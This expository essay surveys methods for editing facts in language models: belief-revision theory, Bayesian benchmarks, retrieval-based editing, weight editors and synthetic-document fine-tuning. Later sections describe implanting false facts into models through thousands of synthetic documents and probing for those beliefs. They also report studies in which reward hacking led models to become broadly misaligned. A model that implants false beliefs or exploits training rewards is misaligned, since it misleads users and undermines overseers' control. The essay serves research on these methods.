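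Adam Grove showed in 1988 that such a ranking is equivalent to an arrangement of possible worlds in nested spheres. The innermost sphere contains the worlds that fit the agent's current beliefs, and each larger sphere adds worlds that are less similar to those. To revise by $p$, the agent finds the smallest sphere that contains worlds where $p$ is true, and believes whatever holds in all the $p$-worlds there. An agent who learns that Ana works in Lyon will conclude that she has a new employer if worlds where people change jobs are closer to the centre than worlds where laboratories move, or that her laboratory has moved if the order is reversed.

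AGM therefore describes how a rational agent uses a ranking of its beliefs to choose which to give up, but the agent has to supply the ranking. Gärdenfors's advice to keep natural laws rather than single facts would protect the rule for Ana's city, but it doesn't help the agent choose whether to revise her employer or the laboratory's address.

Nobody can infer the ranking from the agent's current opinions either. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they hear that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for the subsidy, but Bob expects her not to. Two language models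 could likewise give the same answer to every question before an edit and justifiably give different answers afterwards.

### A corrected mistake or a changed world

AGM assumes that the world stays the same while the agent learns more about it. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1991), in *On the Difference between Updating a Knowledge Base and Revising It*, reserved the word "revision" for this case and used "update" for recording a change in the world. The edit (Ana, works at, Sud Lab) could be either, and its consequences differ:

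| Question | The old fact was a mistake | Ana has changed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Where did Ana work last year? | Probably Sud Lab | Norte Lab |
| Has she worked in Porto? | There is no longer a reason to think so | Yes |
| Does she speak Portuguese? | Her job gives no reason to think so | Quite possibly, since she used to work there |

*On the Semantics of Theory Change* (Revesz, 1993) illustrates the distinction between revision and update with a jury. If a distant relative calls the defendant a social drinker, and a close relative who knows the defendant better says the defendant is an alcoholic, the jury should revise its view. If one witness says the defendant bought a gun in January and another says the defendant sold it in February, both can be right, and the jury should update its view.

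The formal difference lies in what "closest" is measured from. Let $\psi$ be the old information, $\mu$ the new, and $Mod(\cdot)$ the set of worlds in which a sentence is true. Revision selects the $\mu$-worlds closest to the old information as a whole:

$$Mod(\psi\circ\mu)=Min(Mod(\mu),\le_\psi)$$

Update takes each world $I$ that was possible before, finds the $\mu$-worlds closest to it, and combines the results:

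$$Mod(\psi\diamond\mu)=\bigcup_{I\in Mod(\psi)}Min(Mod(\mu),\le_I)$$

Suppose an agent knows that a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both, and then learns that there is a book on it. The distance between two worlds is the number of facts on which they differ. Under revision, the world with only a book fits the old information, so the agent concludes that there is no magazine. If the agent learns instead that somebody has just put a book there, each old possibility changes separately to the closest world that has a book. The book-only world stays as it is, and the magazine-only world becomes one with both, so the agent can't tell whether there is a magazine.

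Revesz proves that no operator can satisfy both the revision postulates and the update postulates. A weight editor that receives only a triple and treats all triples alike therefore can't be right both when an edit corrects a mistaken belief and when it records a change in the world. Some edits in existing benchmarks make sense only as corrections. For example, CounterFact changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, but a person's mother tongue doesn't change in adulthood. The event descriptions in *EVEDIT* instead make each edit an update by dating the change.

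Researchers still disagree about how to formalise updates. In *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, Herzig and Rifi tested ten update operations against Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates and found that most operations violated most of the postulates. They argue that all but one of the violated postulates are undesirable. *A knowledge based framework for belief change part II* (1994) shows that Katsuno and Mendelzon's theory depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in artificial intelligence.

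### Degrees of belief

A Bayesian agent gives each possibility a credence, so it doesn't have to pick a single explanation for an edit. Suppose the agent initially gave a 2% chance that Ana had moved to a laboratory in Lyon and a 0.1% chance that Norte Lab had moved there. It then learns that she works in Lyon. If these are the only explanations and can't both be true, the first now has a credence of 0.02 / 0.021, or about 95%. The calculation resolves the view update by dividing credence between the explanations, but only because the agent already had credences about how often people and laboratories move. The constraint solver in *BeliefBank* weighed a model's confidence in its old facts, which is a different quantity.

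The traditional argument for keeping credences in line with the laws of probability is about betting. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a credence of 0.6 in one outcome and 0.5 in the only alternative. The agent should be willing to pay 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 if the first outcome occurs, and 0.50 for the same bet on the second. If it buys both bets, it pays 1.10 and gets back 1, whichever outcome occurs.

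### A small model with an exact target

Nobody knows what credences a rational agent would form from the training data of a commercial language model. Hase and colleagues therefore built a small world in which they could calculate those credences. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata and limited the world to ten relations, arranged in five pairs in which one relation influences the other. For instance, where people studied affects their occupation, and where they were born affects their citizenship.

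They generated 204 million tokens of text from this world in an artificial language, with sentences such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". They deliberately made the text noisy. Each of the 100,000 facts had ten simple sentences, at least six of which gave the true object. Other sentences labelled a statement true or false, or combined statements with "and", "or" and "not". Hase and colleagues trained an 83-million-parameter model from scratch on about five passes through this text, and the model memorised more than 90% of the facts.

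The ideal agent is a Bayesian model that learns from the same text by counting. It starts with one imaginary observation of every possible object, then adds the real ones. Suppose there were only two schools, and the first appeared seven times in the text and the second three times. The second school would have a probability of (3 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 0.33. The model treats an edit naming the second school as just enough further observations to raise its probability to at least 0.95, which in this example is 148.

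For a property that depends on another, such as occupation, the agent averages over the possible values of the first property:

$$p(o_d\mid s,r_d)=\sum_{o_u}p(o_d\mid r_d,r_u,o_u)\,p(o_u\mid s,r_u)$$

Here $s$ is the person, $r_u$ and $o_u$ are the upstream relation and its object (the school), and $r_d$ and $o_d$ are the downstream ones (the occupation). Suppose an edit makes the new school 95% likely and leaves the old one at 5%. If 80% of the new school's former students are politicians and 10% of the old school's are, the probability that this person is a politician should become 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.77.

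The researchers edited the language model with low-rank fine-tuning at rank one, applied to matrices in the MLP layers for 40 gradient steps. In this setting the method closely resembles ROME. They created 5,000 test cases and scored an answer as accurate if it matched the Bayesian model's most probable one:

| Question about | All edits, before | All edits, after | Downstream answer should change, before | Downstream answer should change, after |
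|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| The same subject's downstream property | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Another subject, edited relation | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Another subject, downstream relation | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Edits always succeeded on their own prompts and hardly affected other subjects. But when an edit should have changed the answer to a downstream question, the model gave the right new answer in only 1% of cases. For example, one edit gave Grace Stone Coates a new place of education. In this world, that made "politician" a more likely occupation for her than "Hollywood producer", but the language model didn't make that change.

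The probabilities show the same pattern, but the decline looks less severe. On these downstream questions, the average gap between the language model's probabilities and the Bayesian ones rose from 0.34 before the edit to 0.59 after it. The model's probabilities were thus already poor before the edit, even though nearly all its top answers were correct.

### How much the result shows

Some of the model's incoherence predated the edits. Hase and colleagues checked whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation added up to one, and found an average error of 0.22 before the edits and 0.23 afterwards. The corresponding errors for "and" and "or" stayed at 0.34 and 0.21. (These two tests treat the two statements as independent, which is reasonable because the second was chosen at random.) The model had evidently memorised sentences with these words without learning what the words meant.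 But editing increased the gap between the probability of an object and the probability that the corresponding statement "is true" from 0.40 to 0.52, so the model often produced the new fact without also classifying it as true.

The model was also tiny by current standards. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that it lacked basic logical abilities that larger models have, and that a larger model might do better on the same test.

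The choice of ideal agent matters too. The Bayesian model estimates Coates's occupation entirely from where Coates studied and what people from each school do, and gives no separate weight to sentences in the corpus that state the occupation. An agent that gave them weight might reasonably go on believing in the Hollywood career. The target also assumes belief revision, because it treats the edit as more observations of an unchanging fact. If Coates had instead recently enrolled at a new university, nobody would expect an immediate change of profession. Hase and colleagues accept that many Bayesian models are defensible. An accuracy of 0.01 therefore shows that the edit did not spread along a dependency in the training data, but it is weaker evidence that the resulting beliefs were irrational.

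### Larger models

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine weight editors on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which are nearly a hundred times larger. They had no Bayesian target, but they did test whether an edit respects the meaning of "not". After an edit that makes English Darrieux's mother tongue, a model should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". They also tried the reverse, editing with the negated sentence and testing with the positive one. These are the percentages of cases in which Llama, edited with MEMIT, produced the edit's object:

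| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 |

Only the values in the first column should be high. In the last row, the edited model seldom repeated the object after "is not", so Liu and colleagues' conclusion that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets is too strong. On the other three datasets, the editors seem mainly to have linked the subject's name to the new object, regardless of the words between them. This is plausible because such editors change what the model computes at the subject's last token, before it reaches "is" or "is not".

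Here too, part of the failure occurs in unedited models. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37% to 71% of cases. For example, they answered "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?"

Liu and colleagues also asked the edited models whether the new statement was true or false. With MEMIT on Qwen, the edit succeeded on 93.4% of Multi-CounterFact prompts, but the model judged only 37.3% of the statements correctly. So the weakness that grew after editing in the 83-million-parameter model also appears in much larger models.

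### Updating on evidence in the prompt

Larger models do better when the new information is in the prompt. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compares how far a model's probabilities moved after a piece of evidence with how far the model's own likelihoods implied they should move. In one example, the model rated how likely Shakespeare and Jane Austen were to be a speaker's favourite author, before and after the speaker expressed a preference for social observers. The correlation between actual and expected changes was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.74 for a Qwen model with about 15 billion parameters. But every model moved too little, and the Qwen model's log odds shifted only about half as much as its own likelihoods required. All the models had only been pretrained, not trained to follow instructions.

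Other models err in the opposite direction. In an example from *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model with a strong prior belief was given new evidence in its prompt, and its credence fell to 0.51, as if it had no prior. A formal Bayesian combination of the prior and the evidence gave 0.74.

Filbry and colleagues tested more recent models in an invented world of protein classes and laboratory experiments, where the models couldn't rely on memorised facts. The models generally violated Bayes' rule without a reasoning stage. Modern models that had one calculated the exact probabilities if a formula existed, and remained consistent over more than ten observations. When no formula existed, those that could also run code came close to the right answer.

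The strongest current models can update like a Bayesian agent when they reason about explicit evidence, but a weight edit gives them none. Hase and colleagues ask why a few gradient steps that make one answer more probable should correspond to rational revision. Pretraining uses a fixed body of text, and later training uses a fixed set of human judgements, so neither requires a model to revise what it has learned when the world changes. Hase and colleagues do mention one contrary finding, that models sometimes relied more during fine-tuning on sources that had proved informative. The form of training may also matter, since *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that facts implanted by training on synthetic documents carry over to related tasks better than mechanistic edits do.

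### What the request leaves out

Even a perfectly rational model would need more information than a triple provides. Hase and colleagues list twelve open problems with model editing in their preprint and thirteen in the journal version. Several of these problems concern information that the edit doesn't contain and the evaluator doesn't have.

A rational agent's response to new evidence depends partly on its background beliefs, as the philosopher Carl Hempel's raven paradox shows. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple oddly seems to support it. How much support it gives depends on how many objects remain unseen. If the apple was the last unseen object in the world, and every raven so far was black, the question is settled. If there are billions more, the apple gives almost no support. Two rational agents can therefore draw different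 conclusions from the same evidence. An evaluator who finds a surprising answer after an edit can't call it a failure without knowing what else the model believed, and Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on editing that had checked this.

The source of the claim is missing too. "The Space Needle is in London" might come from a trusted engineer or from a user trying to mislead the model. AGM's Success postulate is the most controversial of the six because it requires the agent to accept the claim either way. One alternative, Makinson's screened revision, protects a core of beliefs and rejects any input that conflicts with them. Developers may want a model to fully accept their own corrections but resist false claims from others. Hase and colleagues point out that editing benchmarks don't distinguish these two cases.

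Full acceptance is also hard to test on the most radical edits. If a model is edited to believe that the moon is made of cheese, nobody can say whether it should also believe that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Less fanciful edits raise a similar problem. When biologists classify a new species as a vertebrate, the chance that it is venomous should change, but few people could say by how much. If half the annotators say 10% and half say 90%, the average is 50%, which none of them believes.

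Keeping beliefs coherent takes time and computation. People who make a puzzling observation think about it for a while and then get on with their lives. Hase and colleagues consider this rational, because an agent that spent all its time tracing consequences would never achieve its other goals. They recommend giving editing methods the same amount of compute when comparing them, which researchers had not been doing.

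### Does a model have beliefs to edit?

Judging a model against a rational agent makes sense only if the model is something like an agent. One rival view is that a language model simulates the many people who wrote its training text. On this view, beliefs belong to whichever writer the model is imitating at the moment, not to the model itself. An edit to Ana's employer then doesn't specify whose belief should change. It might affect the model's imitation of a news reporter but not its imitation of Ana's old colleagues, which would look like a failure to generalise.

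Another view is that the model is like a database, a store of text that people consult. A database does not aim to be truthful or consistent. If it returns two incompatible answers, the people who built it are responsible.

The reply to both views is that developers later use human feedback to train models to give truthful, consistent answers, whoever wrote the text they learned from. Hase and colleagues cite an argument, which Hofweber and Hase helped to develop, that this training is enough for a model to have beliefs of its own. They don't treat the matter as settled, because nobody knows how far such training takes a model from imitating authors to having beliefs. Their own 83-million-parameter model was trained only to predict noisy sentences, so it is a poor candidate for having beliefs, and its failure is little evidence about models trained to be truthful.

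If a model has beliefs, it can express a credence in two ways. It might give the answer "Sud Lab" a probability of 80%, or it might give a probability near 100% to the reply "Sud Lab, I am 80% sure". An editor who raises the probability of "Sud Lab" to 95% may leave the stated confidence at 80%. Training on human feedback leads models to state their uncertainty in words and can make the underlying probabilities less reliable, so it isn't clear which an editor should change.

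These views also differ on who has to work out what follows from an edit. If a model is a truth-seeking agent, developers could hope to supply one fact and let the model adjust the rest. If it is closer to a database, developers have to infer that Ana now works in Lyon and make sure that the model's outputs reflect this.

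## Working out consequences in advance or when asked

A database can work out that Ana is now in Lyon either when somebody asks or in advance. In the first case, the view that lists people and their cities exists only as a query, which the system runs each time somebody asks. Ana's city is correct as soon as her employer changes, because there is no stored row to update, but every question requires a new search through two tables. In the second case, the system stores the rows in what is called a materialised view. Answering then takes only a simple lookup, but the system has to update the rows after each change, for example by delete-and-rederive. Designers tend to store a view if people read it often and compute it on request if its base facts change often.

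A database gives the same answers whether it works out consequences in advance or when asked, as long as it repairs every affected row. Researchers have built both approaches for language models, where the answers differ. Some keep the edit outside the weights and have the model reason from it when asked a question. Others train the model on both the fact and its consequences, so that it can answer without working them out.

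### Stating the new fact in the prompt

In-context editing states the new fact in the prompt without changing the model's weights. Given "Ana works at Sud Lab" and a question about her city, the model only has to combine that sentence with its own knowledge that Sud Lab is in Lyon. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, tested this with short stories that link invented people to real places. In one, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, and the question is what currency is used in the country where he was born. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 8.0% of such questions correctly without the story, 16.0% after MEMIT had written the story's facts into its weights, and 63.1% with the story in the prompt.

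When there are thousands of edits, a system has to select which ones to show the model. In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) proposed MeLLo, which stores each edit as a sentence in an external memory and searches that memory at every step of the reasoning. For example, if a user asks which country Ana works in, MeLLo can retrieve the edit "Ana works at Sud Lab" and then search for an edit about the lab's location.

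1. Split the question. The model writes the first simple question it needs to answer: "Where does Ana work?"
2. Answer it. From its weights, the model gives a tentative answer, "Norte Lab".
3. Search the memory. A separate retrieval model, which represents sentences as vectors, finds the stored edit closest to the question: "Ana works at Sud Lab".
4. Check for a conflict. The language model compares the edit with its tentative answer, finds that they disagree, and changes the answer to "Sud Lab".
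5. Continue. The next question is which city Sud Lab is in. The closest edit is still the one about Ana, which doesn't contradict "Lyon", so the model keeps that answer. It then asks which country Lyon is in and finishes with "France".

MeLLo needs no training, so it also works with models whose weights the user cannot see. Zhong and colleagues tested it on invented edits and on real changes, such as a new head of government. They counted a case as correct if the model correctly answered at least one of three wordings of the question. The table gives the percentage of cases correct when the memory holds the edits for a single case and when it holds the edits for all cases.

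| Method and model | Invented edits, 1 case | Invented edits, 3,000 cases | Real changes, 1 case | Real changes, 1,868 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 11.8 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| MeLLo, GPT-J | 38.9 | 14.2 | 85.9 | 30.7 |
| MeLLo, Vicuna 7B | 38.7 | 10.0 | 84.4 | 51.3 |
| MeLLo, GPT-3.5 | 52.1 | 30.9 | 91.1 | 85.5 |

These were large gains over weight editing in 2023, but accuracy fell as the memory held more edits. A larger memory contains more wrong edits that could be retrieved, and one miss can make the final answer wrong. One test case makes James Watt the creator of *WALL-E* and moves the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing, then asks for the city where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. MeLLo must retrieve both edits to answer, and it can only look for the second after recalling from its weights that Watt worked for the university. Memory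 size doesn't explain all the failures, because GPT-3.5 failed on nearly half of the invented cases even when the memory held at most four edits.

Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *PokeMQA*, blamed the prompt, which gives the model several tasks at once and only a few examples of conflict checking. PokeMQA instead uses two small trained classifiers for conflict checking. A fast one discards most of the stored edits, and a slower one processes the question together with each remaining edit to predict whether the edit applies. They also noticed that models sometimes reached the right answer through wrong steps. For example, a model that still placed Ana at Norte Lab, and wrongly placed Norte Lab in France, would get her country right. They therefore introduced a stricter score that requires every intermediate answer to be correct.

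Another weakness of MeLLo's check is that it detects only direct contradictions. If a user asks which city Ana works in, the model may answer "Porto" from its weights without splitting the question. The retrieved edit, "Ana works at Sud Lab", contradicts "Porto" only when combined with Sud Lab's location. The old answer therefore remains, like a stale row in a stored view. To avoid this, the model has to split every question until its parts match the relations in the stored edits.

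### Training a model to reason from edits

Later methods train the model to use the edits in its prompt. In *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025) present Reason-KE, which fine-tunes Qwen2.5 7B to reason in four stages. The model acknowledges the edits, assesses which are relevant to the question, applies or ignores each one, and then reasons to an answer. If the prompt contained edits to Ana's and Bruno's jobs and the question was about Ana, the model would write that Bruno's job is irrelevant before continuing.

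Wu and colleagues put the relevant edits in the prompt and added irrelevant ones. Here are average accuracies on two-, three- and four-hop questions, in percent:

| Method | No irrelevant edits | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 43.5 | 36.9 | 35.7 |
| PokeMQA | 53.8 | 47.1 | 45.6 |
| EditCoT | 62.6 | 32.6 | 33.9 |
| RAE | 78.8 | 71.0 | 67.9 |
| Reason-KE | 93.8 | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| Reason-KE, trained to give only the answer | 92.0 | 50.6 | 38.4 |

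EditCoT revises a chain of reasoning to fit the edits, and RAE retrieves facts and prunes those that seem redundant. MeLLo and PokeMQA ran on DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model than the 7-billion-parameter one used for the other results. Even so, with no irrelevant edits, MeLLo's accuracy dropped from 80.9% on two-hop questions to 9.3% on four-hop ones.

In the last row, the fine-tuned model did almost as well without a written chain when every edit in the prompt was relevant, but it lost more than half its accuracy when the prompt also included four irrelevant edits. This weakness is easy to miss on the benchmark because the final answer in 1,852 of the 3,000 test cases is itself the new object in one of the edits, so a model can often succeed by copying it.

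However, Reason-KE's scores may be too high. Wu and colleagues trained on all 9,218 MQuAKE cases with invented edits and tested on a set of 3,000. They state that the two sets do not overlap, but Zhong and colleagues describe the smaller set as a sample of the larger one. The experiment also did not test searching a large memory, because the prompt always contained the edits the model needed.

Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) restored that search in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. Their system, CoT2Edit, retrieves an edit with the same kind of retrieval model as MeLLo and passes it to a model trained to reason from edits. They trained this model first on worked examples, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in the right format. On MQuAKE questions that tested the effects of an edit, CoT2Edit scored 92.0% with Llama 3 8B,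 compared with 78.7% for EditCoT and 65.4% for IKE, an in-context method without training. AlphaEdit, a newer weight editor in the same family as MEMIT, scored 73.6%.

These figures are more useful for ranking methods than for judging how much progress any of them has made. ROME scored 60.4% by this measure but averaged 8.8% in Wu and colleagues' tests with a different model, so this measure is probably more lenient than theirs. CoT2Edit also learned from 2,000 MQuAKE cases, and its training changed some of its answers to unrelated questions. On unrelated zsRE questions, IKE kept 100% of the original answers, CoT2Edit 73.1% and AlphaEdit 30.7%.

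The time these methods take follows the same pattern as with views. For ten zsRE edits on Llama 3 8B, MEMIT took 183 seconds to change the weights and 1.57 seconds to answer the questions. CoT2Edit took no time to install the edits and 1.93 seconds to answer. At these rates, MEMIT would make up the 183 seconds only after about 500 rounds of the same questions, and a new batch of edits would put it behind again. However, CoT2Edit requires one training run of up to four hours, and its answers would be longer for questions with more steps.

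### The argument for leaving the weights alone

Pinter and Elhadad (2023), in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, argue against treating language models as editable stores of facts, because both the models' knowledge and the edits are too unreliable. They prefer architectures that keep facts in documents and use the model for language and inference, so that correcting a fact means correcting a document. They also recommend attribution methods, which trace generated text to identified sources. An answer with a source attached has something like a recorded justification, which a reader can check and an engineer can withdraw. They want developers to avoid uses of language models that depend on editing, though they don't ask researchers to stop studying it.

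Liu, Xu and colleagues, who tested edits with negated sentences, share some of these doubts. They argue that researchers should establish whether edits change a model's semantics or exploit unknown shortcuts before developing the methods further. Hase and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from similar problems. They consider editing a necessary line of research that needs better foundations, because deployed models should be able to learn new facts over time and developers should be able to control individual beliefs.

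Pinter and Elhadad recognise that a document may conflict with what is in the weights. *Believe It or Not* describes an experiment where this went wrong. The researchers had a language model write 20 persuasive system prompts for each of 24 false facts and used the most effective one. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct then relied on the false fact when it wrote code or made estimates. But it often went back to its original belief when the researchers told it to answer from common sense and first principles, or had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

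The claims were false, so giving them up was arguably right. But a model would face the same pressure to give up a true but surprising update. If a user insists that Ana has always worked in Porto, the model's weights support the user's claim, and only one sentence in the prompt contradicts it.

### Writing consequences into the weights

Like RULE-KE, K-Edit installs an edit's consequences as further edits. Markowitz and colleagues take these consequences from a knowledge graph, which works like a computed view because changing one link updates every path that uses that link. Suppose an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister. K-Edit installs that edit, follows the graph from Sunak to his wife, and adds a second edit that completes "The spouse of the United Kingdom Prime Minister is" with "Akshata Murty". The sentence omits Sunak's name so that the model has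 to use the first edit to complete it.

GPT-J answered 14.5% of MQuAKE questions correctly after editing with K-Edit, compared with 8.1% after editing with MEMIT. That is still low, given that the unedited model answered 43.4% of the original questions correctly. Markowitz and colleagues also removed the extra edits that matched links in the questions, to check whether those edits had supplied the test answers. Accuracy was then 11.5%, so about half of the gain had come from consequences that were not among K-Edit's edits.

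PropMEND tries to avoid needing the list of consequences at editing time. It trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to modify an ordinary fine-tuning step so that its effect spreads to more of the new fact's consequences. Each training example pairs a new fact with questions about its consequences, and the procedure for each example is as follows.

1. Compute the gradient for the fact alone, meaning the direction in which ordinary training would move the weights.
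2. Let the hypernetwork transform this gradient.
3. Apply the result to get temporary weights, $\tilde W$.
4. Measure how well the model with these weights answers the questions, and adjust the hypernetwork to do better.

The loss in the last step is

$$L_e=-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\log p_{\tilde W}(a_i\mid q_i),$$

where $q_i$ is one of $P$ questions about consequences and $a_i$ is its answer. A further term discourages changes to the model's other outputs. Once the hypernetwork has learned, an engineer supplies only the new fact, and the first three steps produce the edit.

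An earlier method, MEND, used paraphrases of the fact in step 4. When Liu, Durrett and Choi put paraphrases back into a version of PropMEND that edits fewer layers, its accuracy on the questions about invented people fell from 56.7% to 10.6%. On RippleEdits questions whose answers don't appear in the edit, PropMEND scored 22.4% with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 12.7% for MEMIT, the next best weight editor. Putting the fact in the prompt matched PropMEND's score.

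### Training on thousands of documents

Synthetic-document fine-tuning supplies a model with many consequences of a new fact. Anthropic's alignment researchers published a pipeline for it in April 2025, and *Believe It or Not* builds on that pipeline. A language model starts from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the new fact is true. It proposes kinds of documents that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, then writes and revises thousands of these documents. The target model trains on them as it would on ordinary text.

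The description can also settle questions that a triple would leave open, such as whether a year on Earth would still have the same length if gravity followed an inverse cube law. All the documents can then be consistent with that answer. The event descriptions in *EVEDIT* play a similar role on a much smaller scale.

The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 synthetic documents for each false fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. Writing the documents for one fact cost about $80, or $16 with a cheaper model. One set of documents claimed that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers then asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Training on documents and prompting both led models to use the implanted facts in tasks like these,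 except for many of the most implausible facts. AlphaEdit did poorly, even with many more rewordings of each claim.

The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. Models trained on more varied documents did much better on questions about indirect consequences, while their answers to direct questions hardly changed. The more varied documents may have stated more of the consequences, as a larger stored view contains more rows, or variety may help a model connect the fact with what it has already learned. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

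Beliefs implanted this way also withstood most challenges that undid beliefs set by prompting. When the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked what it actually believed, its agreement with the implanted facts fell only slightly. Varying how long Qwen3 32B reasoned before each answer, up to about 1,200 tokens, had no consistent effect. In one transcript, the model mentioned the common advice of 350°F but still chose 450°F.

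According to *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), alignment researchers now widely use the technique to create models with known flaws for study, and Anthropic trains Claude on synthetic documents that fit the constitution it wrote for the model.

### Consequences that nobody wrote down

An editor that stores consequences has to reach those that its designers didn't anticipate. Liu, Durrett and Choi tested this directly. They held back some real-world entities, such as particular countries, and some relations, such as a country's currency, while they trained the hypernetwork. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about the invented people:

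| Method | Entities and relations both seen | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| MEMIT | 16.0 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| PropMEND, larger version | 98.5 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 17.8 |
| Story in the prompt | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |

PropMEND slightly outperformed the prompt when its training had covered both the entity and the relation, but fell far behind when it had covered neither. The larger version, with about twenty times as many hypernetwork parameters and more than seven times as many training examples, almost solved the familiar cases but gained only 0.1 points when the entity and relation were both new. More training of this kind apparently taught it more about particular relations, but not how to propagate facts in general. Liu, Durrett and Choi tested only one edit at a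 time, on models with at most 3 billion parameters, and found that PropMEND tended to make long answers worse.

Nobody has run the same test on the synthetic documents in *Believe It or Not*. A set of 40,000 may well mention many of the consequences that the evaluation covers. The paper's results depended more on how plausible the fact was to begin with. The probability that the unedited model gave the false answer explained about 60% of the variation on most measures of success. After training on the inverse cube law, a model used that law to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text that stated it. The model had two incompatible beliefs available, and the wording of the request determined which one it used.

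The researchers also looked for such differences inside a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 true and 20 false facts and trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to pick out the false ones. The probes caught most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. A detectable difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a fact, because the probes may have picked up on quirks of the synthetic text, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

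In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to change what models conclude from their own reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a training task to earn a high score. Models that learn to do this can become misaligned in other ways too. Jose and Stastny trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping that a model which later learned it would not conclude that it was misbehaving. The models came to describe reward hacking favourably, but the hoped-for consequence did not follow, and they still became broadly misaligned once reinforcement learning had taught them to do it. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can predictably create new associations but have unpredictable effects when they have to override old ones, at least at the scales they tested.

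### When the implanted fact spreads too far

If an edit is wrong, working out its consequences can make other beliefs wrong too. A model trained to believe in the inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find exoplanets. This counted as success in the experiment because the new estimate follows from the implanted law, but it would mislead anyone who relied on it. A mistaken sentence in an external memory can do similar damage, but an engineer can delete it. To remove a belief trained into the weights with thousands of documents, the engineer would have to restore an earlier copy of the model or train it again, and further training might not undo everything the first round changed.

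The belief can also appear in answers where it is irrelevant. In a first version of the pipeline, which used only synthetic documents, models sometimes mentioned the implanted fact when answering questions only distantly related to it. This happened less often after the researchers added ordinary web pages to the training data, and less often still when they also put a marker in front of each synthetic document and excluded the marker from the training loss. A locality test made up of facts with short, fixed answers could easily miss this problem, because the model may still answer each question correctly.

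### Coherent weights or coherent answers

If a system retrieves the right edit for every question and reasons from it, the weights can go on associating Ana with Porto indefinitely. The model's first guess is provisional, as in MeLLo's loop, so nobody needs to find every trace of the old belief. People who see a language model as one part of a larger system would judge coherence by the system's answers. Reason-KE's results suggest that coherent answers depend heavily on the reasoning, since the same model without that reasoning was easily misled by irrelevant edits.

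Those who want coherence in the weights can point to tasks that are difficult for retrieval because they give the retrieval model nothing to search for. A request for oven software need not mention baking temperatures, and a question about a bakery's repair bills is even less directly related to them. Prompted models in *Believe It or Not* handled such tasks because the relevant fact was always in the prompt. With thousands of edits in memory, a system would have to recognize that oven temperatures affect repair bills before it could retrieve the right edit, so it would already have done much of the reasoning that the edit was supposed to trigger.

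Further training raises the same issue, because it changes the weights and not the external memory. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the models' stated approval of reward hacking did not control what they learned next. But telling the models in a prompt during reinforcement learning that reward hacking was acceptable did prevent the broader misalignment. So an edit kept outside the weights can be enough even during further training, if whoever runs that training includes it. The two positions differ on whether developers can count on that. Coherent answers are enough if the model always has the edit and time to reason, but a model that must sometimes act without them can rely only on its weights.

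## What multi-hop tests show about edited models

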